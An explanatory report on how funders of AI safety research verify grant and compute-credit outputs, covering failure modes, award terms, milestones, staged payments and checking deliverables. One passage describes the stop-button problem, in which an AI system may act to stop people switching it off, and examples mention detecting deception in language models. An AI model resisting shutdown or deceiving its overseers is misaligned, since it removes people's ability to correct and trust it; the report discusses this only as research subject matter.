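# Verifying the outputs of externally funded AI safety research, and how grants and compute credits get misused

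## What funders of AI safety research pay for, and what can go wrong

AI safety research aims to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), evaluation of what models can do, interpretability (studying how models work internally) and research on governance. Some researchers work at AI companies. Many others work in universities, nonprofits and small independent teams, using money or computing power from philanthropies, governments and AI companies. The funder typically sees a proposal at the start and a paper, a codebase or a short report at the end, but very little of the work in between. Verification means finding out how the support was used and what it produced.

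### Forms of support

Most support comes as grants, which provide money for a stated purpose, usually without a guaranteed result. Nobody can promise a discovery, so funders who want discoveries have to accept that some grants will produce none. A contract suits work that the funder can specify in advance. For example, a government institute might order 500 test questions about laboratory safety and refuse to pay if half of them duplicate an existing test.

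A fellowship stipend pays a person to do research for a fixed period. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring. The company expects each fellow to produce a substantial output, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models). Mentoring also helps with verification, because a mentor who works closely with a fellow sees effort that a distant grantmaker cannot.

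Compute credits are prepaid allowances for using an AI model or a cloud computer, and their size varies a lot. Anthropic's usual award is $1,000, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Its staff review applications once a month and sometimes receive thousands in a single week. OpenAI awards up to $1,000, reviews applications every three months and lets the credits expire after a year, according to its *Researcher Access Program application*. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, according to *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). These credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A day or two of an expert reviewer's time may cost as much as a $1,000 award, which limits how much checking makes sense for awards of that size.

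Funders pay a prize only after a researcher has produced a result. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for researchers who study jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), whom it directs to a bug bounty programme that rewards such work. Prizes leave the risk of failure with the researcher, which spares the funder from paying for work that produces nothing but excludes people who cannot afford to work for months unpaid.

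### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It finds most of its grants through its own research, though it has also issued open calls, such as its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety work. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest.

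| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 226 | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy (mainly advises large donors) | $60m | not given | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | none | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 89 | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $20m |
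| Manifund (open platform for small grants) | $6m | 234 | $6m |

Many of these numbers are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, doubles half a year's growth in a running total on the organisation's website. The *Bulletin*'s full list adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion in 2026, but some of that money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

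The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders assesses applications. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports a total of $34.33 million, well above the advance estimate of $10–20 million. For 2026, the fund assigned $10–20 million and six recommenders to the main track of its round.

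The Long-Term Future Fund made relatively small grants. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing managers explain that they chose to shut it when they stepped back because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as intended. EA Funds has launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team, starts with about $1 million and typically makes grants below $150,000.

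Governments now fund safety research too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a coalition that also includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application, shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then made the final choice. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients could also get cloud computing, credits and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. Applications have closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

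AI companies also pool money with philanthropies. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several foundations in late 2023, holds over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals.

### Why checking is hard

Economists call it moral hazard when one party pays for effort it cannot observe. The problem is severe in research, where six months of careful work on an idea that turned out wrong can leave the same public trace as six months of doing nothing.

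A research grant that produces nothing is much weaker grounds for suspicion than an ordinary supplier's failure to deliver, because sound research projects often fail. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to yield modest returns or none, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. In an invented example, 2% of grantees never do any work, and 70% of the honest ones also produce nothing. Out of every 1,000 grants, 20 idle grantees and 686 honest ones then have no results, so the probability that a grantee without results was idle is 20/706, or just under 3%, barely above the original 2%. If only 10% of honest projects produced nothing, the probability would be 17%. A funder who backs speculative research therefore learns little from outcomes alone about whether a grantee did the work, and has to look at notes, code, logs and conversations held during the project.

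Few people have time to check what grants produce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell called this a low-confidence, 20-minute estimate. The *Bulletin* lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving alone, but that count probably includes people who do other jobs. On Hazell's figures, each grantmaker directs tens of millions of dollars a year, and at Coefficient Giving good proposals waited too long or went unfunded because nobody was available to evaluate them. Staff who cannot keep up with new applications are unlikely to spend many hours on old grants. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee.

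A second problem is that the field is small, so the people best able to judge a piece of interpretability research are often the author's former colleagues, competitors for the same money, or past grantees of the same funder. Funds and their managers also come and go, and what a manager knew about a grantee's record may be lost when the manager leaves. The AI Safety Fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Long-Term Future Fund's team is dispersing. Donors to these funds face the same problem. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* concludes that its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund cannot carry over to the successor, which has a different team and scope.

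Finally, some outputs stay private for good reason. A study of how to get dangerous biological advice out of a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. EA Funds leaves some grants out of its public database when it agrees with the grantee that the work needs privacy, and includes them only in aggregate reports. Hazell found that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, so he had to ask readers to trust him. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret result is valuable, so someone with access has to check it for them.

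### Four questions

Asking whether a grant "worked" runs together several things that a funder can check separately.

1. Does the output exist? Someone has to be able to open the paper, run the code or load the dataset.
2. Did these resources produce it? A real paper may predate the grant, or another funder may have paid for it.
3. Is it true? The reported results should survive a second look by someone who did not produce them.
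4. Is it useful? A correct result may still change nothing about how anyone builds, tests or governs AI.

A yes to one question is only weak evidence of a yes to the next, and questions further down the list tend to take more work to answer. Confirming that a public dataset exists takes minutes, while its usefulness may stay unclear for years. Research that honestly reports a failure can do well on all four questions. If a team tests a promising lie detector for language models, finds that it does not work and documents why, the write-up exists, the grant paid for it, the finding is true, and other teams can avoid trying the same approach.

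### The ways an award fails

Six kinds of failure come up again and again in what follows. The examples are invented.

- Non-delivery is the absence of any promised output, without a reasonable account of why. A researcher takes a six-month stipend, publishes nothing and stops answering email.
- Misreporting is a false or misleading account of the work, the findings or the spending. A team tries its monitoring method on ten models and reports only the three on which it worked.
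- Diversion is the use of money or compute for something other than its purpose. A student with credits for safety tests uses them to run a friend's customer-service chatbot.
- Double charging means billing two funders for the same work. A nonprofit claims one researcher's full salary from two foundations and tells neither about the other.
- Relabelling presents ordinary capability work, which makes models more powerful, as safety research. A group already building a faster coding model adds a paragraph about reliability and applies for a safety grant.
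- Capture is influence by a funder or another interested party that bends the choice of topic, the findings or their publication. A laboratory softens a criticism of a company's model because its credits from that company are due for renewal.

Some of these are hard to separate from legitimate practice. Two funders may properly share the cost of a project, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund even offers pledges that match outside donations to encourage other donors. Double charging is wrong because each funder believes it is paying for work that the other has already covered. Relabelling is even harder to define. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to Stanford researchers who study a training method that may make a model's behaviour easier to predict and steer. UK AISI openly describes part of the plan as a test of whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance.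 This is a legitimate safety project with a capability benefit, and a reviewer who went by keywords alone could easily misjudge it. A more useful test is whether the safety question shaped the work.

Capture differs from the rest in that the funder may be the cause, so the funder's own checks are poorly placed to find it.

### How often it happens

No public count of misuse in AI safety funding exists. What there is consists of testimony and a few cases.

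Hazell's testimony is fairly reassuring. In two and a half years as a grantmaker, he found that the vast majority of people he dealt with were relatively honest and well-intentioned, and that attempts to fool him were much less of an issue than he had expected, though he adds that "there are grifters out there". This is one person's experience at one funder, and grantmakers don't notice the deceptions that succeed, so his account can't establish how common deception is.

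In the clearest case of theft, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. The figure comes from *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's analysis of the institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that American nonprofits file with the tax authority. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* both list the 2009 return, but ProPublica provides no figures extracted from it, so the exact sum here relies on the 2011 analysis. The loss was about an eighth of the institute's 2010 revenue, which ProPublica gives as $914,898.

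The institute went to court to recover the money. Donors learned little, at least in public, about what had gone wrong. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had seen no satisfactory authorised account of what happened or where the case stood. He also saw no clear metrics or goals that the institute was holding itself to. MIRI now publishes outside accountants' reports starting with 2012 and full audits starting with 2016. Although donors' money was lost either way, the case concerns theft from an organisation's assets and is not evidence that researchers there misused an award.

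Funders can also commit fraud. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, used stolen money to make large philanthropic grants to causes that included AI safety. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a recipient of $33,000 who had spent most of it on legitimate work considers what to do with the remaining $6,000, and favours returning it to the victims or donating it.

Public research agencies outside AI safety have a longer record of prosecutions. In 2010 the head of a Dallas technology company pleaded guilty to misappropriating part of a $2 million federal grant (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *NIST Grantee Pleads Guilty to Misuse of Federal Funds*, 2010). *Former UCSD Professor Admits Fraud, Agrees to Forfeit $180,000* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2016) concerns a former research professor whom prosecutors charged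 with fraudulently obtaining millions of dollars in government grants and contracts. These cases don't show how common misuse is in AI safety, where the grants, recipients and rules are different. The Dallas plea followed an investigation by the Commerce Department's inspector general, whose job is to look for waste and fraud. Private foundations have no investigators with comparable legal powers, so the shortage of known cases in AI safety is only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

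## Writing an award that can be checked

What a funder can check later depends largely on the agreement both sides sign at the start. If the grantee promises "progress on interpretability", no reviewer can tell whether they delivered it. If the agreement has no clause on records, the grantee may have no duty to produce any when someone doubts a result.

Two British public funders of AI safety research publish their standard terms. The *Grant Funding Agreement* is the template for Alignment Project grants paid by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department. The *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research and runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

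### Purpose and deliverables

The purpose clause determines what counts as diversion. Both agreements restrict the money to activities described in a separate annex or schedule. Both also rank their documents in case they conflict, and the original application comes below the funder's letter, the conditions and the other annexes. A promise that appears only in the application may therefore count for little. A funder who chose a team because of such a promise should copy it into the description of the work.

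An award is easier to check if it states what its purpose excludes. In a February 2025 call for software teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) ruled out general software development, AI-agent products for individual sectors, and any notion of AI safety without formal quantitative guarantees. Exclusions like these give a reviewer a firmer basis than keywords for challenging relabelled work.

Deliverables are the outputs that the grantee promises. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a May 2026 call for provably secure software, includes sample targets to show applicants how specific theirs should be. One concerns SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. At minimum, the team would build and verify three named parts of the protocol. A more ambitious version adds the machinery for running several channels over one connection, and the stretch goal is a complete replacement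 server. These tiers let a funder recognise partial success without arguing about whether the whole project failed. The sample also specifies that the software must withstand a remote attacker who has no login but can send any bytes.

### The test each deliverable must pass

In an invented example, a proposal promises to "develop improved methods for detecting deception in language models". Almost any activity would satisfy that. A checkable version might read:

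> By the end of month 9, the team will deliver a code repository and a report comparing its lie detector with a simple baseline, in which a second model reads the transcript and guesses. The comparison will cover three named open-weight models. An outside researcher will hold back 300 test dialogues until the team has finalized its detector. The funder will accept the work, whether or not the detector beats the baseline, if an outside engineer following the team's instructions reproduces the main accuracy figures to within two percentage points, using at most 20 hours on one rented processor.

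The new wording specifies a date, the models, who will run the test, and how much computing it may take. The main cost would be the engineer's time, perhaps a day or two. The last sentence of the wording matters most for research because the team can control whether it runs a fair comparison but not the result. A funder who pays only for favorable results will tend to receive favorable reports.

A team can still game a deliverable like this by choosing a weak baseline, or by promising something it has already finished. The funder can guard against both by agreeing the baseline in advance and asking what already exists when the grant starts. In June 2025 a second call under the same title, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked applicants to propose quantitative metrics and measure a baseline for each with off-the-shelf tools. Applicants also had to predict how the metrics would change over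 two years, allowing for general improvement in AI. Without that allowance, a team could take credit for progress that came from new model releases rather than its own work.

### Records, publication and budget

ARIA requires grantees to store results with "document trails that allow reconstruction of key decisions and conclusions". Its staff may visit the premises at a reasonable frequency to assess progress, and it can audit the use of the grant for up to seven years after the funding ends. DSIT has similar audit rights, which extend to the National Audit Office, and can ask for any information it reasonably needs to establish how the recipient used the money. The seven-year record-keeping rules are mainly about money, though, and give invoices, receipts and accounting records as examples. Storing experiment logs, model versions and failed runs costs little compared with trying to reconstruct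 a deleted experiment, so a funder who expects to need them should name them in the award and say how long the grantee must keep them.

Publication terms must specify what becomes public, when, and who sees the rest. In its letter, ARIA asks for 30 days' notice before publication where practicable, and at least 48 hours in any event, so that it can discuss a possible patent. It can comment but can't veto publication. Under the 2026 security call, teams keep ownership of the software they build but must publish the specifications and proofs, because outsiders can't trust a proof they can't inspect. For hazardous work, the award could name someone outside the team to read the full version.

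Budget terms deal with double charging as well as overspending. DSIT's agreement requires recipients to declare any other funding for the project before they accept it, and the department may refuse permission. It may also refer a recipient to the police for dishonestly and intentionally obtaining undeclared funding for the same purpose. ARIA also bans duplicate funding and asks for a quarterly report on how the grantee used the money.

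Compute should have its own budget line. ARIA's security call expects teams of two to four people to budget up to £200,000 for compute in each eight-week cycle, which could easily exceed their salaries. A sensible rule might let a grantee move up to 10% between budget lines without asking, which would cover small purchases such as a laptop, and require the funder's written consent for larger changes, such as moving half the salary budget to cloud computing.

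### Payment and changes of plan

DSIT pays for work after it is done. Its template lists a deliverable, an amount and a payment date or milestone for each month. Before paying a claim, the department must be satisfied that the grantee has delivered that period's work and has already paid for it. This leaves very little public money at risk, but the grantee has to finance the work until DSIT pays.

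The two funders handle changes of plan differently. DSIT's recipients may not change the funded activities at all, while the department may change them, or the size of the grant, by giving reasonable written notice. Read literally, these terms suit research poorly, because a team that discovers in month 3 that its method can't work ought to do something else. The agreement does offer some flexibility, because DSIT reviews each grant monthly and can then redefine the performance measures or ask for a remedial plan. ARIA has a simpler process, in which grantees may change the project with prior written agreement and both sides sign the variation.

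Whichever rule applies, the funder should keep the original target on file next to the new one, with a sentence or two on why it changed. Otherwise a team can miss every original goal and still have a perfect record because someone rewrote the goals.

If a key researcher named in an ARIA award can't continue, the grantee has 60 days to nominate a successor or agree to transfer the grant elsewhere, subject to ARIA's approval. Small safety grants often depend on one person, so this clause may matter more for them than most of the financial clauses.

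### Milestones and go/no-go reviews

A milestone is a stated result, due by a stated date, that helps a funder decide whether a project continues. A go/no-go review is a stricter form, in which the team must meet stated criteria to receive the rest of the award. Before the project starts, the funder needs to settle the date, the evidence the team must bring, who decides, and which decisions that person can make.

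ARIA's February 2025 call is a good example. It offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for projects of 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after the first 12, when ARIA could continue, redirect or close each project. By then, teams building the core software would have to show that they could define what it needed to do, and teams building the user interfaces would have to identify, design and test a small set of them. Both are realistic goals for a first year, although the software definition had to be "comprehensive", which leaves plenty to the programme director's judgement.

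A 27-month project that spends evenly has used 44% of its money by month 12. ARIA therefore adds quarterly milestones, which applicants draft and then revise with its staff, and light reporting on progress and costs. It makes sense for applicants to write the first draft because they know the work best, but they can also set themselves easy targets, which the funder has to catch during the revision.

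American defence research has long used go/no-go reviews. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how Tony Tether, who took over the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2001, made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. The model later spread to other agencies, including ARPA-E, which has funded high-risk energy technology since 2009.

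### What happened at ARPA-E

ARPA-E provides some of the best data on this kind of management, though its projects are in energy, not AI. Its staff can expand or shrink a project's budget or timeline, or abandon the project. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, analysed the agency's internal records and found that staff changed projects frequently, and changed timelines more than anything else. Staff made these changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million tended to do worse than one that finished at $2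 million without a cut.

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make mission-oriented research funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risk at the start. The comparison fits that view, since it suggests that managers were identifying weak projects. But it also fits the possibility that the cuts themselves hurt the projects. A team that loses a third of its budget, for example, may lose a researcher halfway through an experiment. Because managers used performance to choose which projects to cut, the records can't separate the two explanations.

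The study also cannot show what would have happened without active management, because that would take a comparison group, such as similar projects that the agency promised to leave alone. Nor does it establish whether the money saved did more good elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues point out that short-term measures such as patents and papers may miss the rare success that justifies a programme of this kind. For example, a manager who ended nine poor projects and one future breakthrough would look good on those measures.

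Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to a National Academies review of ARPA-E. I would not read much into that connection, but in 2018 their work was the only quantitative analysis based on internal data from any agency of this type, and nobody else had checked the result with comparable access.

### What happens when funders withhold money

Most of the evidence on withholding payment comes from a much simpler requirement, that published papers be free to read. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, held back 63 grant payments because papers broke its open-access rules. By Wellcome's count, compliance rose from roughly 55% in 2012 to roughly 69% two years later. Other things also changed in those years, including the habits of journals and universities, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the penalty.

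Larivière and Sugimoto (2018) compared a dozen funders with open-access rules. About 90% of papers funded by Wellcome or the US National Institutes of Health were free to read, compared with 23% of those funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Wellcome and the NIH had both penalised breaches, which suggests that penalties improve compliance. But biomedical researchers also have a large, well-established public archive for their papers, and social scientists have nothing quite like it.

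Open access is close to an ideal case for withholding money, because anyone can check in a minute whether a free copy exists, and a researcher who has already written the paper can usually make one available in an afternoon. It seems reasonable to expect similar results for other small, visible duties, such as depositing a dataset or filing a final report. These figures don't show whether withholding money makes anyone do better research.

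### How AI safety funders stage awards now

Coefficient Giving tied part of its largest AI safety grant to the recipient's capacity to spend it. The recipient, Resolution, is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and related experiments. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million, just under a third of the total, that depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs.

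These conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers Resolution can't recruit and compute it can't use. Those are serious risks for a new organisation, and dated milestones for theoretical research are hard to write. But Resolution could hire well, use all its compute, learn very little and still receive the money under the conditions as announced. The announcement also gives no thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what would count as success in hiring.

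Terms of this kind matter more when approval is quick, because a funder who checks less beforehand has more reason to check during the project. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports shorter investigations across its programme, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved another grant, of $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation.

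The same funder stages support for new organisations through separate grants. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of AI safety initiatives, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of award:

| Stage | Amount | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test an idea and build a team | $200,000–$2m | 9–18 months |
| Seed, to launch and grow | $2m–$20m | 18–36 months |
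| Scale, for strong teams and large plans | $20m to $200m or more | not given |

If a first grant disappoints, the funder can decline the next application, which is much easier than ending an award early. Founders may apply for the next stage before the current one finishes, perhaps after only three months. This helps teams that are moving fast, but a tenfold increase in funding could then be based on three months of evidence, most of which would be about the team and its plans.

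ARIA has changed course the most. Its June 2025 call offered £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop machine learning for the Safeguarded AI programme, and required applicants to find outside commitments worth at least another 20%. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*. It then stopped the selection before making an award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon supply many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

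Stopping at that point kept £18 million free for other work. Applicants bore part of the cost, since anyone outside the paid group would have had to prepare a 30-to-50-page application at their own expense. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applied projects but let the existing ones run to their scheduled end, and it considered extensions for a few exceptional teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. This seems fair, because the teams had kept their side of the agreement and ARIA had changed its view of the field. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks each project as active or closed, so readers can't tell whether a closed project finished or stopped early.

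The 2026 security call makes the stages much shorter. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent "red team" then spends a week trying to break it, and in the eighth week the builders review the results and agree a new target with ARIA. The builders receive grants, but the red team gets a service contract with acceptance criteria and payment milestones, since ARIA can specify an attack report in advance. ARIA expects to spend £2–3 million of the £20 million budget, or 10–15%, on the red team. Most safety grants could not support that proportion, and they rarely produce software that people might rely on to protect a power grid.

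### What staging saves

Suppose a funder awards £600,000 for an 18-month project that spends £33,333 a month. The team does good work for the first four months, worth £133,333, and then stops producing. The table counts everything the funder has paid beyond that sum as lost, assuming none of it is recovered. Recovery is sometimes possible, but it is slow.

| Payment terms | Paid | Lost |
|---|---|---|
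| Everything in advance | £600,000 | £466,667 |
| 80% in advance, 20% held back until the end | £480,000 | £346,667 |
| Three equal tranches, in months 1, 7 and 13 | £200,000 | £66,667 |
| Three tranches, with 20% held back until the end | £160,000 | £26,667 |

The holdback does little here because most of the money is gone before anyone checks the work. It works better near the end of a project, when a team has done the research but still owes a dataset or a report. The £120,000 gives that team a strong reason to finish, much as it did for Wellcome's researchers, but it won't motivate a team that has already given up.

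Tranches reduce losses only if somebody notices the problem. If each review has a 50% chance of missing it, the average loss under three equal tranches rises from £66,667 to £216,667. A reviewer who reads only the grantee's own summary may well miss problems that often.

Reviews also cost money. If each one takes £5,000 of staff time, counting both sides, two cost £10,000. Compared with full advance payment, they save £400,000 on a project that stalls in month 5. They would break even if about one project in 40 stalled this way, assuming that reviewers always noticed the stall and never ended a sound project by mistake. The second assumption is more worrying, because a funder who ends a difficult but sound project may never find out what it lost.

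### Objections

Many researchers worry that a team that loses its funding for missing a milestone will choose milestones it is sure to reach, and that the unlikely ideas that justify philanthropic or public risk-taking will disappear from proposals. DARPA's experience is consistent with this. Azoulay and colleagues report that the share of the agency's funding going to academic researchers fell by half in the period when Tether expanded go/no-go milestones. But Tether was also moving the agency towards applied military work, which could explain the fall on its own.

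Milestones work best when they specify a question for the team to answer. "Show that the detector works on three models" encourages researchers to make safe choices or exaggerate. A team can meet "establish whether the detector works on three models, and document the result well enough for others to repeat the test" even if the detector fails. The funder can then pay the tranche in full for a well-documented negative result and decide separately whether the next stage is worth doing. Researchers will believe this only if they see it happen, so it helps to renew funding for some people whose first idea failed. Prizes and other retrospective payments avoid the need for milestones, but they suit only researchers who can afford to wait for the money.

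Complaints about paperwork are more ordinary and often justified. DSIT asks for monthly performance reports and yearly assurance from an independent auditor. That is tolerable on a £1 million grant, but the smallest Alignment Project grants are £50,000, and the same duties could take up a noticeable part of the award. ARIA asks for light quarterly reports and fuller ones for a few agreed milestones, which seems easier to defend. Releasing a $1,000 compute credit in stages may be enough control.

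Late payment can do more harm than either. Under DSIT's terms, a recipient claims for a month's work by the tenth working day of the next month, and the department pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even with instant approval, the money for January could arrive in the middle of March. The £600,000 project above would have spent about £80,000 of its own money by then. A university can cover that, but a three-person nonprofit may not. ARIA also requires its grantees to get written consent before they borrow in connection with a grant. Strict payment terms can therefore exclude small teams, however honest or able they are.

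Paying each tranche in advance and reviewing the work before paying the next solves most of this, but leaves one tranche at risk. The funder can make the first tranche smaller for a team it doesn't know, or pay the cloud provider directly. A final holdback should be small enough for the team to survive without it for a few months. In the example project, 20% is more than three and a half months of spending. A 5% holdback, or £30,000, would be easier on the team and is probably still enough to get a report written.

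Teams also need some protection against a funder that ends a grant early. DSIT's template cuts the notice period for ending a grant without fault from three months to 30 working days, which makes it hard to offer anyone a secure job. ARIA gives 60 days and pays unavoidable costs that the grantee can prove, up to the limit of the grant. These terms make stopping a project somewhat more expensive for ARIA, but they also make it easier for a good researcher to accept an award that might stop.

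## Confirming that the output exists

Once an award lists its deliverables, someone has to check that they exist. This takes little expertise. An assistant who has never trained a model can tell whether a link works, whether a repository contains any code, and whether the funded researcher is among a paper's authors. For an ordinary grant, checking might take an hour or two of staff time, plus some waiting for replies.

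### How to check

1. List what the team promised. The list should come from the award and any signed changes to it. A final report describes what the team did, so a checker who starts there is unlikely to notice a missing dataset.
2. Collect a permanent address for each item. For a paper, this could be a DOI, a registered identifier that keeps working when the publisher moves the page. For code, it should point to one exact version. Personal websites disappear, so the funder should also keep its own copy.
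3. Open everything. A repository may contain only a title and a promise of code to come, and a dataset link may lead to a request form that nobody answers.
4. Match the dates and authors to the award. A paper that appeared three weeks after the money arrived probably describes earlier work. A public archive's date stamp is better evidence than the dates in a code history, which come from the author's own computer.
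5. Check that the work credits the funder. Authors can add a credit line at no cost, so it is weak evidence that the grant paid for the work. But if a paper thanks four funders, each of them has a reason to ask what the others paid for.
6. Ask about anything missing, and keep the answer with the list.

Here is how the file might look for an award like the earlier lie-detector example.

| Promised | What the checker found | Entry |
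|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Opens; first version dates from month 2 | Delivered |
| Report on three models | Opens; covers two models | Ask about the third |
| 300 test dialogues | Link leads to an empty folder | Ask for the files |
| Talk to the funder's staff | Slides and a recording | Delivered |

The team may have good answers to both questions. Perhaps the third model's developer withdrew it, and the dialogues exist but nobody remembered to upload them. At this stage, the checker only needs to find out, and what to do about a bad answer is a separate decision.

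A grantee's failure to reply is poor evidence that the work wasn't done. ACX Grants, a small programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, spent about $3 million over two rounds on projects ranging from deworming drugs to AI policy. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Alexander asked grantees for updates and publicly reviewed each of the 73 grants. Thirteen of the 40 grants in the first round had no update that year, but for about half of those, a website or professional profile still showed what had happened. Many grantees said his request had gone to their spam folders. Alexander had also not noticed that one project, which repeats psychology experiments, had been running for years and had finished eleven of them.

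Regular contact with grantees helps funders confirm that an output exists. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described informal phone calls with grantees about every six months, covering progress, problems and next steps. A call is a good way to learn why a dataset is late, but it can't replace opening the dataset, because it is easy to give a fluent account of progress.

### When there is no paper to find

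For private work, the outside reader named in the award opens the full version and signs a short note listing what the team promised, what the reader saw and when. The reader can also record a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. If a dispute arises years later, the funder can use the hash to confirm that it is looking at the same document. The hash doesn't show whether the work is good or who did it, but it is still much better than the grantee's word. Outsiders have only the grantee's word for one biosecurity grant in the ACX list, where the team thinks the project went well and asked to keep the details private.

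A project with a negative result should still produce a write-up. Two or three pages would normally be enough to explain what the team tried, which models it used, what numbers it got and why it stopped. Notes and logs from different months make the account more convincing because they are harder to produce afterwards than a summary. People can still fabricate data, and detecting that takes different checks. Returning the money can also be an honest outcome. One ACX grantee, who was studying how the brain represents uncertainty, did this and moved on to something else after finding that the project would need more work than the programme could realistically fund.

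Career-training grants pay for someone's time, so the award should describe how they will use it. For example, a software engineer might promise four months of full-time study, two small projects and applications to at least five research jobs. A checker can look at the projects and ask to see the applications. Alexander mostly looked at where people ended up. The programme had helped one anonymous grantee to interview for a professorship, and that person got the post and now leads AI safety research at a university. Another grantee sent no update, but Alexander found that he runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.

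A later job is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the grant led to it, because people who win such grants may be likely to find those jobs anyway. Judging grants by later jobs also counts some good outcomes as failures. An engineer who studies for four months, does the projects and decides that research isn't for them has used the money as intended.

### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games, a small company, to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The game was supposed to explain this to the public and to people in technical fields.

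Almost two years later, Nicolae, an outsider, went through the fund's public database to see what had become of its grants. In *Review of Past Grants* (2024), Nicolae reported finding no mention of the game online apart from the fund's own entry. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator from 2020, but had since stopped developing it and published the source code. Nicolae guessed that this simulator was the main track record behind the application.

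The fund manager who had been the grant's primary evaluator replied in the comments. He agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done very much with the grant, though something might still come out. He called it a bad grant in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. But he thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas, and he said the fund had made the grant when money was abundant and good opportunities were hard to find. In his experience, most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. He added that $100,000 would buy only two to five months of an engineer's time at market salaries.

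A colleague at the fund described some of how it administers grants. All grantees sign an agreement that covers record-keeping, monitoring and when the fund can recover its money, and they report on progress every six months. This grant had no staged payments. The colleague believed that the grantee had worked the promised hours but did not give the evidence publicly, and wanted to consult the grantee before disclosing more about the application. Nobody in the discussion identified themselves as the grantee, so the grantee's account is missing.

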